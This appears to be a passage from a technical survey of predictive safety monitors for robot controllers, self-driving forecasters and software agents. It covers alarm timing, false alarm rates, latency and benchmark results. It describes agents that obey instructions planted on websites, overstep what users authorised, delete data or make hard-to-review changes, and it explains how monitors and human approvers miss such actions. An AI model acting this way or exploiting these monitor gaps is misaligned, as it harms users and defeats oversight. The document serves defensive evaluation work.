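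*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor reads the model's internal state and learns from successful and failed runs. The paper suggests that alarms may come before the failure, but it compares alarm times with human-marked failure times only in aggregate, which can hide many late alarms. In the paper's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped.

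*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which aims to predict failures. FIPER raises an alarm only when the robot has a series of unfamiliar observations and its sampled plans also don't settle into a few clear options.

| System | Test | Result | When the alarm came | Predicts or notices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Real robot pushing a chair, 20 runs | Flagged all 10 failures and 1 of 10 successes | 9.6 s into the run, on average | Notices |
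| FAIL-Detect | Real robot folding a towel or cleaning up a spill, 50 runs | About 74% balanced accuracy | As the failure became visible, in the examples | Mostly notices |
| SAFE | Simulated tasks absent from its training | Ranked a failed run above a successful one 78% of the time | After a freeze or slip, in the real-robot examples | Mostly notices |
| FIPER | Five tasks, two of them on real robots | Flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes | 30% of the way through the maximum run length, on average | Aims to predict, but no timing against the mistake |

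Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The FAIL-Detect figure is biased upward because it averages the scores of whichever version did best in each test. None of the four results includes how long before the failure the warning came.

FIPER's false alarm rate is far above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues targeted. The threshold with the best overall score has no statistical guarantee, and many test runs involved unfamiliar objects or starting positions. With a threshold that has a guarantee for familiar conditions, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of failures and raised its alarms later, 47% of the way through a run.

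Römer and colleagues also found that a monitor can appear accurate by measuring how long a run lasts. If it adds up risk scores over the whole run, failed runs get higher totals partly because they last longer. Such a monitor raises many of its alarms after successful runs would already have ended. STAC and one version of SAFE add up their scores this way.

### Timing the alarm against the mistake

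In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted an alarm as timely only if it came no later than the mistake. They collected 3,180 runs and had Gemini 3.5 Flash mark the moment of failure in the video of each failed run. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of a failed run before that moment, because they reasoned that later steps would teach it what a failed run looks like rather than what leads up to the failure.

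The table shows the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 40% per run. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20%.

| Monitor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, unfamiliar skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8% | 39.0% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 62.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 25.1% |
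| SAFE, version without memory | 56.8% | 23.5% | 40.1% | 20.2% |
| STAC | 24.6% | 21.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

VLA-TuG improves on SAFE in simulation, including for skills that neither monitor saw in training. On an unfamiliar task with a real robot, both perform close to chance. STAC scores low at prediction, which fits its stated purpose of detecting failures.

An alarm counts as timely even if it comes in the same step as the mistake, so a timely alarm may leave no time to act. Each step in the simulated tests lasts 400 milliseconds. The scores show how often alarms were timely, but not how early they came.

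VLA-TuG's calibration method helps an operator decide whether to trust its alarms. It looks for a threshold that keeps both false alarms and late or missed alarms within set limits, and gives none if the data can't support both limits. For most targets, it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 tests. When it did give one, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the target.

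### When can the robot still recover?

A robot can sometimes recover from a mistake, and it can also be beyond recovery before any mistake is visible. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore measured warnings against an estimated point of no return. They ran the OpenVLA controller 500 times on ten simulated household tasks. For failed runs, they returned the simulation to saved moments and let the controller continue four times from each, with some randomness. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment after which the success rate stays at or below 10%, counting continuations from that moment and from each later one tested.

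One monitor estimates the probability of failure from the controller's internal state. Its test set contained 51 failed and 44 successful runs that were not used in training.

| Alarm threshold | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Successful runs flagged | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

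Podolinsky and colleagues report a rate of 20 control steps a second for a related benchmark. At that rate, these lead times would be 9.5, 8 and 3.5 seconds. The lead times cover only the failures the monitor caught in time.

The monitor may have produced such long warnings mostly by detecting which tasks are hard. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of its attempts to put a book in a caddy and in 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A monitor that ignored the robot's movements and flagged every run of the four tasks with the lowest success rates would have warned at the first step. Over all 500 runs, it would have caught 54% of the failures and flagged 27% of the successes, almost the same as the middle row of the table.

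The controller's internal state may still help predict failure beyond what the task alone reveals. The monitor ranked a failing run above a successful one 68% of the time over the first 80 steps, and 75% of the time over steps 240 to 319. Ranking the runs by task alone would be right about 70% of the time. A test on unfamiliar tasks, like the one Podolinsky and colleagues ran, would show how much of the warning comes from what the robot is doing rather than from the task it was given.

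Four continuations give only a rough estimate of the point of no return, and some fail because little time remains. The estimate also reflects only OpenVLA's ability to recover, so a safety filter with a better backup manoeuvre might still rescue the robot after that point.

### Rolling a grasp forward by one second

Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) avoid most of these timing problems by forecasting one event, the closing of a gripper. Their monitor, *ContactGuard*, starts half a second before the planned closure. It encodes images from three cameras as a list of numbers and uses a world model to predict how those numbers will change under the robot's planned movements. The prediction covers one second in 30 steps, so it ends half a second after the gripper is due to close. A simple classifier then estimates from the predicted state whether the grasp will fail.

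This is clearly prediction, since the gripper is still open when the monitor produces its output. In live tests, the robot paused for five seconds after each warning and then attempted the grasp anyway, so the researchers could check whether it failed. They ran 50 attempts for each object. The last two columns show how often a failed grasp got a higher risk score than a successful one.

| Object | Failed grasps flagged | Good grasps flagged | Ranking from the present images alone | Ranking from the forecast |
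|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% | 83% | 96% |
| Box | 100% | 25% | 84% | 97% |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% | 83% | 93% |
| Towel | 76% | 4% | 86% | 90% |

Overall, the monitor caught 82 of 94 failed grasps and would have stopped 13 of 106 good ones. It was worst at catching failures with the towel, probably because it is hard to see on camera where the gripper meets the cloth.

Part of the monitor's advantage over using present images alone comes from knowing the planned movements. A classifier that received the movements and the present images, but no rollout, ranked box and towel grasps almost as well as the full monitor. The rollout made a clearer difference for the cup and the pencil. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the planned movements for good grasps with movements from failed ones, the predicted risk rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object, so the forecast responds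 to the planned movements.

All these accuracy figures are for a one-second rollout, so they don't show how far ahead the forecasts stay useful. The method is meant for contacts whose outcome depends on the next few movements. Zheng and colleagues write that longer tasks would need repeated forecasts or a hierarchy of them.

Other robot monitors also forecast a short time ahead. *HELM* (2026) trains a small network to predict whether a failure will occur within five steps. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) predict the state after the robot's next series of movements and combine that state's risk with the risk visible now. They scored monitors on a scale that rewards early alarms in failed runs and silence in successful ones. With OpenVLA, the present view alone scored 0.671 and the forecast alone 0.683. Combining them raised the score only to 0.701, because most of the information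 was already visible in the present view.

A monitor can also use a world model only to detect failures. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that compare each predicted change with the observed one. A large difference can reveal a slip quickly, but only after it has begun. For longer tasks, *Foresight* (2026) uses a large world model's internal predictions to detect failures, but says that computing these predictions may take too long for robots that must react quickly.

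### Eight seconds of traffic

A car's monitor has to predict how people will move, as well as objects. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a widely used benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo, models receive about one second of recorded motion and predict where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next eight seconds. The benchmark scores the predicted positions at three, five and eight seconds, and allows larger errors at the later times.

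The table compares those allowances with a simple calculation of forecast error. If a forecaster predicts that the car ahead will hold its speed but the driver brakes gently at 2 m/s², the predicted position is off by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds.

| Seconds ahead | Allowed error along the direction of travel | Allowed error to the side | Error if the driver unexpectedly brakes |
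|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 m | 1 m | 9 m |
| 5 | 3.6 m | 1.8 m | 25 m |
| 8 | 6 m | 3 m | 64 m |

The allowances are for fast-moving road users and shrink for slower ones. They are the organisers' tolerances, not measured errors, but they imply that a forecast can be three times less precise at eight seconds than at three and still count as good. Forecasting a single path isn't enough because, as the last column shows, one ordinary decision by another driver can produce an error several times the allowance within three seconds.

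Forecasters therefore submit up to six possible paths for each road user, and a forecast counts as a hit if any one of them is close enough to what actually happened. But a car's monitor has to estimate how likely each path is and decide whether to brake for the dangerous ones before it's clear which path is right. A forecaster can score well on the benchmark and still produce many false alarms or put too much confidence in the wrong path.

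Many decisions require less than eight seconds of lookahead. The braking car described earlier, travelling at 20 m/s, had to predict 2.7 seconds ahead to stop for a stationary obstacle. That obstacle's position was certain, but a pedestrian at the kerb may step out with less than 2.7 seconds' warning.

### Two seconds or two steps

Two seconds can allow many chances to prevent physical harm. The robot in the *ContactGuard* tests updates its movements 30 times a second, so it has 60 control cycles in two seconds. A motor controller running at 200 cycles a second has 400. Each cycle changes the motion only slightly, and new measurements keep arriving, so a monitor can start slowing the robot on weak evidence and let it continue if the danger passes. There are fewer real decisions than control cycles, however, because a vision-language-action model that plans 400 milliseconds at a time makes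 only five new plans in two seconds.

A monitor cannot instantly stop a moving robot or vehicle. A car at 20 m/s covers 40 metres during a two-second warning, and its brakes need time to work. A warning is useful only if its lead time is longer than the time needed to check it and bring the system to a safe state.

A software agent may cause harm with a single command, which leaves no smaller movements to correct. The PocketOS agent's command to delete a storage volume took about nine seconds to complete, but once the agent had sent it, there was no further step for a gate to block. A warning two seconds before the data disappeared would have come too late, although a robot could have stopped with the same warning.

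A software gate can often hold a command before it runs for as long as the monitor needs, because the files and databases usually won't change in the meantime. A forecast made one step ahead can then prevent all the harm, even if it takes several seconds to compute. If a robot is about to close its gripper, a forecast that slow would arrive after the grasp.

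## What do false alarms and delay cost?

A software gate can hold a command until a slow forecast is ready, but this makes the user wait. If the forecast is a false alarm, the agent changes a plan that was fine, or a person reads an unnecessary warning. The delay and disruption are small for a single action, but they can add up over a long task.

### Thirty safe steps

Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with three single-action monitors, GuardAgent, HarmonyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on recorded runs from WASP, a benchmark that tests agents against instructions planted on websites. HarmonyGuard checks the agent's output against written rules and suggests corrections. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI, classifies text according to an operator's rules.

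If a monitor flags a share $f$ of safe actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe task of $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| Monitor | Safe actions flagged | Safe 30-step tasks interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 2.5% | 53% |
| SafePred | 4.5% | 75% |
| HarmonyGuard | 5.2% | 80% |
| GuardAgent | 6.2% | 85% |

Even the monitor with the fewest false alarms would interrupt more than half of these tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, a monitor could flag no more than about 0.17% of safe actions.

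Real errors are not quite independent. A monitor that misclassifies a company's own file server as an outside website will flag every upload to it, so false alarms cluster in the tasks that use the server. If all of SafePred's false alarms fell in a tenth of the tasks, it would wrongly flag 45% of the actions in those tasks and none in the rest, but the average would still be 1.35 false alarms per 30-step task. Errors spread more evenly than chance would interrupt more than 75% of tasks. Interruptions may also lead to more checks, since a revised plan may need more steps.

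A monitor can also have a low false alarm rate because it flags fewer actions and so misses more harm. Chen and colleagues don't report recall for this test, but they report accuracy of 90.6% for SafePred and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Together with the false alarm rates, these figures imply that SafePred caught more of the unsafe actions, whatever share of all actions was unsafe. If 30% were unsafe, SafePred caught about 79% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b about 71%.

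### One harmful action in a thousand

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how common harm is. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 4.5%. It flags 90 harmful actions and about 4,500 safe ones, so only about 2% of its warnings are correct. Perfect recall would add only ten correct warnings, which would leave the share at about 2%.

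In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Harmful actions | Precision with 4.5% false alarms | Precision with 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

This problem is hard to see on safety benchmarks because so many of the actions in them are unsafe. In Chen and colleagues' test, at least 16% of the actions must have been unsafe. If fewer had been, GuardAgent's accuracy would have been above the reported 78.9% even if it had missed every unsafe action. A monitor's warnings can be mostly right on such a benchmark and still be almost always wrong in an office where the agent rarely does anything dangerous.

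### False alarms in deployed coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for monitors that decide whether a coding agent can take an action without asking the user. Neither company says its monitor makes an explicit forecast, but the figures show what false alarm rates are possible in ordinary use.

Auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its agent Claude Code, screens each action with a fast first stage, then uses a slower second stage to reconsider the actions flagged by the first. According to Anthropic's figures, which the blog gu-log (2026) summarises, the first stage alone mistakenly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the two stages together flagged 0.4%. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would interrupt 11% of safe 30-step tasks.

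The full system has a low rate of false alarms, but it also missed 17% of real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, as the security company Backslash Security points out. That figure comes from only 52 examples.

OpenAI's agent Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews any request to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer denied seven of the other 720 and approved the rest. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

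The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false alarm rate would be 0.9%. But users often approve requests without reading them, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

Error rates from routine work don't carry over to harder cases. Researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on 128 deliberately varied requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clean up build files. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of their study, the monitor flagged 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of 142 unsafe ones (81%). A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and many of the requests were ambiguous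 about what the user had authorised. Still, the false alarm rate was fifty times the one from ordinary traffic, which suggests that operators should measure it on their own tasks.

### What people do with frequent warnings

Many systems respond to a possible danger by asking a person, which works only if the person reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

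A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed six that a tester had refused.

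The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repeated requests may have worn down their attention, but part of the fall may have come from careless testers, who approve everything quickly and so get through more requests. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

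People also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information to judge. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. A lookahead monitor could help by describing the likely effect on the user's files instead of displaying the command.

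Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so a system should not treat it as evidence that the user wants the same action approved in future. The same caution applies to training a monitor on users' past decisions.

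These studies concern routine permission requests, not forecasts of harm, but a lookahead monitor could easily have the same problem. At SafePred's false alarm rate, a person would receive about 50 false warnings over 37 tasks of 30 steps each. By the time a correct warning appeared, the person might have stopped reading them.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

Suppose an action has a probability $p$ of causing harm that would cost $L$, and an intervention that always prevents the harm costs $C$. Letting the action run costs $pL$ on average, while intervening costs $C$. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

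$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the intervention works only with probability $e$, it prevents an average loss of $epL$, so the threshold rises to $C/(eL)$.

In this example, repairing the system's Python after the upgrade breaks it would take eight hours, or 480 minutes. That figure and the others are invented, except for the catch rate of the person who approves out of habit, which is about the same as that of Anthropic's testers.

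| Response | Minutes it costs | Chance that it prevents the harm | Worthwhile when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to revise its action | 1 | 60% | 0.3% |
| Ask an attentive person | 5 | 90% | 1.2% |
| Ask a person who approves out of habit | 5 | 14% | 7.4% |
| Halt the task | 30 | 100% | 6.3% |

When several responses are worthwhile, the best is the one with the largest value of $epL - C$. If an attentive person is available, the monitor should let the action run when the risk is below 0.3%, request a revision from 0.3% to 2.8%, ask the person from 2.8% to 52%, and halt the task above 52%. If the only person available is tired and approves out of habit, asking is never the best response. The threshold for halting then drops from 52% to 15%, and the monitor should request a revision from 0.3% to 15%.

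Under this rule, a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful. If only 2% of its warnings are right, a warning means a risk of about 2%, which in this example justifies a revision but not a question or a halt. If the harm would amount to 1,000 lost hours, as the loss of a production database might, halting is the best response at any risk above 0.4%, so the same warning justifies a halt. Measures that make harm reversible, such as Railway's delayed deletion, reduce $L$, so the operator can tolerate more risk without interrupting the agent.

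An operator needs a probability to apply the rule. ProbGuard supplies one, though with a large margin of error when it has few recordings. The scores from SafePred and DreamGuard are not probabilities, so the operator would have to record how often warnings at each score are right.

### Waiting one more step

Halting now may be premature if the next observation will show whether the danger is real. Suppose that observation will settle the matter. If harm is on its way, let $q$ be the probability that it becomes unavoidable before the monitor can use the new evidence. Waiting then costs, on average,

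$$p\,\big[\,qL + (1-q)\,C\,\big]$$

compared with $C$ for halting at once. With a 20% risk, a 30-minute cost of halting and a 480-minute repair:

| Chance that waiting makes the harm unavoidable | Average cost of waiting | Cost of halting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | Wait |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Wait |
| 27% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Either |
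| 100% | 96 minutes | 30 minutes | Halt |

Moving an internal file into a workspace folder belongs in the top row because the gate can still block a public link later, while the Python upgrade belongs in the bottom row because running the command causes the harm.

A monitor can sometimes gather more evidence before the proposed action runs. Before the upgrade, it could ask the agent to list the programs that depend on the installed version, which changes nothing on the computer. The monitor would then have more evidence without the risk of letting the upgrade run first.

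### When computing time uses up the warning

If the danger keeps developing while the monitor computes, a warning is useful only if

$$\text{lead time} > \text{computing time} + \text{response time}$$

The response time includes everything needed to make the system safe. The car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead needs 33.3 metres to brake, which leaves 6.7 metres, or a third of a second, for computing. A check that takes 25 milliseconds uses half a metre of this, and one that takes 100 milliseconds uses two metres. If the check takes 430 milliseconds, the car travels 8.6 metres before it brakes and cannot stop in time.

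Lin and colleagues timed seven monitors on four sets of recorded agent runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured their own system separately in *ProbGuard* (2025), so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

| Monitor | Time per check |
|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 16–34 ms (average 25 ms) |
| TRACES | 66–106 ms |
| PolicyGuard | 63–128 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 130–446 ms |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 0.8–1.2 s |
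| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 s |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 s |
| ProbGuard, driving | About 100 ms |
| ProbGuard, household tasks | 430 ms, or under 50 ms with stored results |

Each ProbGuard check during driving takes about as long as one of the car's control cycles, so its developers suggest checking only once every ten cycles, or every 0.5 to 1 second. This makes the load manageable, but a danger that appears just after a check goes unnoticed until the next one. At the only tested threshold without false alarms, the average lead time was 0.77 seconds or less in three of the seven scenarios. In those scenarios, a one-second interval between checks could use up the whole warning time.

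If a software agent must wait for each action to be checked, a slow check usually makes the task longer rather than less safe. Over 30 actions, DreamGuard would add less than a second and SafePred roughly four to ten minutes. SafePred's delay is a nuisance to someone waiting for an answer but may not matter for an overnight job.

### How much of the delay comes from forecasting?

Chen and colleagues also measured whole tasks. They report an average latency of 78.5 for the agent alone and 232.6 with SafePred, but they don't give a unit. It is almost certainly seconds per task. The unguarded agent, which ran on GPT-4o, used about 133,000 tokens per task, and a language model can't process that many tokens over a series of requests in 78.5 milliseconds. The 154 seconds that SafePred added would also be enough time for about 20 checks at the speed Lin and colleagues measured on most of their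 benchmarks.

| System | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 78.5 | 133,093 |
| Agent with general safety instructions | 81.6 | 116,333 |
| Agent with written safety rules | 79.2 | 141,986 |
| HarmonyGuard | 234.8 | 158,841 |
| SafePred | 232.6 | 248,082 |
| SafePred-8B | 212.5 | 223,647 |

HarmonyGuard took as long as SafePred, even though it judges one action at a time and doesn't forecast. Both monitors used the same large model, Qwen3-Max, so most of the delay comes from calling a large model rather than from asking it to look ahead. GuardAgent supports this reading, since it doesn't forecast either and still took more than five seconds per check. The comparison between HarmonyGuard and SafePred isn't exact, because both give the agent advice that can shorten or lengthen its task.

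SafePred, which forecasts harm, added about 115,000 tokens per task to the agent's own usage, more than four times as many as HarmonyGuard added. Many of these may be input tokens, such as rules, history and screen descriptions. Language models process input tokens in parallel but generate output tokens one at a time, which could explain why the extra tokens added no extra time.

Zhao and colleagues found larger increases. They tested agents without forecasts, with a forecaster the agents could choose to consult, and with a gate that checked proposed actions and any revisions.

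| Arrangement | Tokens per digital task | Tokens per household task |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Agent may consult the forecaster | 288,096 (2.14 times) | 45,675 (1.02 times) |
| Gate checks proposed actions | 850,448 (6.31 times) | 140,806 (3.15 times) |

The token counts include the history and rules every time the forecaster reads them. If each step adds the same amount of text to the history and the forecaster rereads all of it at every step, it reads 55 such portions in a ten-step task and 465 in a thirty-step task, more than eight times as many. SafePred limits this growth by reading at most seven earlier steps. Some providers also charge less for repeated input, so the bill may rise less than the token count.

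A monitor can also save tokens by stopping a run that would have failed anyway. ProbGuard's developers report that it used 12% fewer tokens on average than the rule checker AgentSpec in household tasks. ProbGuard's own forecasts use no tokens, because they are calculated with a Markov chain rather than a language model.

### Storing forecasts and training smaller models

The simplest way to speed up a forecast is to compute it in advance and store the result, as ProbGuard does for its household chains. A check then takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains, 13 for eight states, 28 for sixteen and under 50 for 32. The method suits short lists of facts, since the number of states grows quickly with the number of facts. A monitor that reads whole screens gains much less, because the same screen, history and proposed action seldom occur together twice.

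Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For SafePred-8B, this took only 36 hours of graphics-card time. The small model cut the delay that SafePred added to each task by only 13%, and the share of tasks that followed the safety rules fell from 99% to 94%, compared with 87% for the agent alone. The small model still has to read the screen and write out its forecast, while DreamGuard is much faster because it skips the writing.

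### Calling the forecaster only when needed

An operator can also run a cheap check on every action and call the forecaster only when that check is unsure. Suppose the cheap check takes 0.1 seconds and passes 8.5% of actions on to a forecaster that takes eight seconds. The average delay is then

$$0.1 + 0.085 \times 8 = 0.78 \text{ seconds}$$

or about a tenth of the delay from forecasting every action. The longest delay is still 8.1 seconds, so this arrangement helps a software agent more than a moving robot.

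Anthropic's auto mode checks actions in two stages. According to Backslash Security, the first stage produces a single token, and the second reasons at length about only the actions the first flags. That reasoning need not include a forecast. The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, cutting the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it can only remove warnings, so the system misses every harmful action the first stage misses, plus any the second stage clears by mistake.

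This is a particular problem for delayed harm. The Python upgrade looks like an ordinary fix, so a quick check for suspicious actions might pass it with full confidence, and the forecaster would never run on the case it was built for. It is better to run the forecaster when an action could affect something outside the task or make a change that is hard to undo.

Codex's sandbox is a trigger of this sort, and it needs no language model. An attempt to replace the system's Python would normally change files outside the folder that Codex may edit, so it would go to the reviewer even if it looked harmless. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox kept 93% of actions from needing review. However, Trębacz and colleagues note that actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, and an agent could still ruin the user's work in the permitted folder.

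Letting the agent decide when to consult the forecaster adds the fewest tokens of any arrangement, but mainly because agents seldom consult it. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, the four models did so in 0% to 16% of runs, which explains why token use rose by only 2%. In digital work, they did so in 25% to 47% of runs. An agent has no reason to request a forecast if it wrongly judges an upgrade to be harmless.

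A monitor can sometimes check a single fact instead of making a long forecast. When a command could discard unsaved changes to code, auto mode first checks whether there are any and passes the answer to its classifier. The check takes little time and can prevent both false alarms and missed warnings.

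## Does looking ahead make agents safer than checking each action?

A forecast is worth its extra delay and tokens only if it prevents harm that a simpler check would miss. Many tests compare an agent under a lookahead monitor with the same agent without a monitor. Far fewer compare it with an agent whose monitor checks only the proposed action, and hardly any vary only the forecast.

### SafePred against a single-action monitor

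The best results for lookahead come from Chen and colleagues, who tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm's tasks involve a browser, office programs, an email program, a code editor and the operating system. Some contain planted instructions, while others test whether the agent misbehaves on its own, for example by taking a careless shortcut. WASP plants instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages, either as plain text or inside web addresses. The published percentages are consistent with 100 tasks from OS-Harm and 84 from WASP.

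GPT-4o carried out the tasks under five arrangements. Two used no monitor and only added text to the prompt, with general safety instructions in one and the written safety rules in the other. The single-action monitor HarmonyGuard and SafePred both ran on Qwen3-Max.

| Arrangement | OS-Harm: within the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: within the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
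| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Written safety rules | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred came first on every measure. It used the same model as HarmonyGuard, so a stronger model can't explain its lead over that monitor. The safety lead is small, though, at six tasks on OS-Harm and four on WASP. A language model decided whether each run followed the rules, and a few of those judgements could be wrong.

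The choice of forecasting model mattered about as much as the choice of monitor. Chen and colleagues ran SafePred on OS-Harm with six forecasting models. Two of them kept the agent within the rules in 98% and 99% of tasks. The other four did so in 92% to 94%, about the same as HarmonyGuard.

WASP also can't show whether SafePred foresees delayed harm, because Chen and colleagues classify all of WASP's attacks as short-term risks. An agent that obeys a planted instruction does something wrong immediately, and checking that action against the user's request can catch it.

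### Forty-four tasks with delayed harm

For delayed harm, Chen and colleagues selected 44 of the OS-Harm tasks. They looked for actions that would make later problems harder to detect, pursue an easy measure in place of the real goal, create a hidden security weakness, or make human review harder. Converted from percentages into tasks, the results are:

| Arrangement | Kept the rules | Completed the task |
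|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41 of 44 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| Written safety rules | 41 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| SafePred without its long-term forecast | 41 | 10 |

The count of 11 long-term tasks completed by SafePred differs from the published figure. The paper's table of long-term results gives a success rate of 35%, but 35% of 44 tasks is 15.4, which is not a whole number. The table probably repeats SafePred's success rate on all 100 tasks by mistake, since that is also exactly 35%. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, including 24 of the 56 short-term tasks (42.9%), which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks (25%).

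The same mistake affects Chen and colleagues' test of SafePred with parts removed. They list the full system's results on all 100 tasks beside the reduced versions' results on the 44. Removing the long-term forecast therefore seems to cut success from 35% to 22.7%, but on the same 44 tasks, the number of successes falls only from 11 to 10.

SafePred broke the rules in none of the 44 tasks. HarmonyGuard and the unguarded agent each broke them in only three, so three tasks was the largest lead SafePred could have had. If SafePred and HarmonyGuard were equally safe, the three tasks on which they differ would all favour the same monitor a quarter of the time by chance. The evidence is weaker still because the 44 tasks form 22 pairs with almost identical names, and the two tasks in a pair probably test much the same thing.

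With general safety instructions, the agent followed the rules as well as it did with SafePred, but it completed only one task, and an agent that does very little rarely breaks a rule. The better argument for SafePred is that the agent followed the rules without this drop in completed tasks, whereas HarmonyGuard cut the number of completed tasks from 10 to 3.

Many of these harms are also less delayed than the Python upgrade. Judging by their names, several tasks involve sending API keys or a confidential spreadsheet, where the damage is done once the message is sent. Others involve insecure code or test results written directly into a program, which a careful reviewer could spot in the proposed action. None of the names refers to a software upgrade. The subset therefore has the same shortage of delayed harms that Chen and colleagues point out in existing benchmarks.

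### A gate on four live agents

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They used HarnessAudit for digital work and IS-Bench for household tasks, with live agents instead of recorded runs. They tested each agent in three setups: without forecasts, with optional forecasts and with a gate. The same model served as agent and forecaster. Like SafePred, the forecaster predicted the next change and summarised later risks in a single judgement.

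HarnessAudit's safety score falls when an agent oversteps its limits on using tools, accessing records or sharing information. Its completion score gives credit for partly finished work. Both scores run from 0 to 100. For IS-Bench, the table shows the share of runs that the benchmark's checks confirmed as both successful and safe. Each cell gives the figure without forecasts first, then the figure with the gate.

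| Agent | HarnessAudit: safety | HarnessAudit: completion | IS-Bench: safe and successful | IS-Bench: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% | 77.6% → 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% | 96.2% → 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% | 98.7% → 94.2% |
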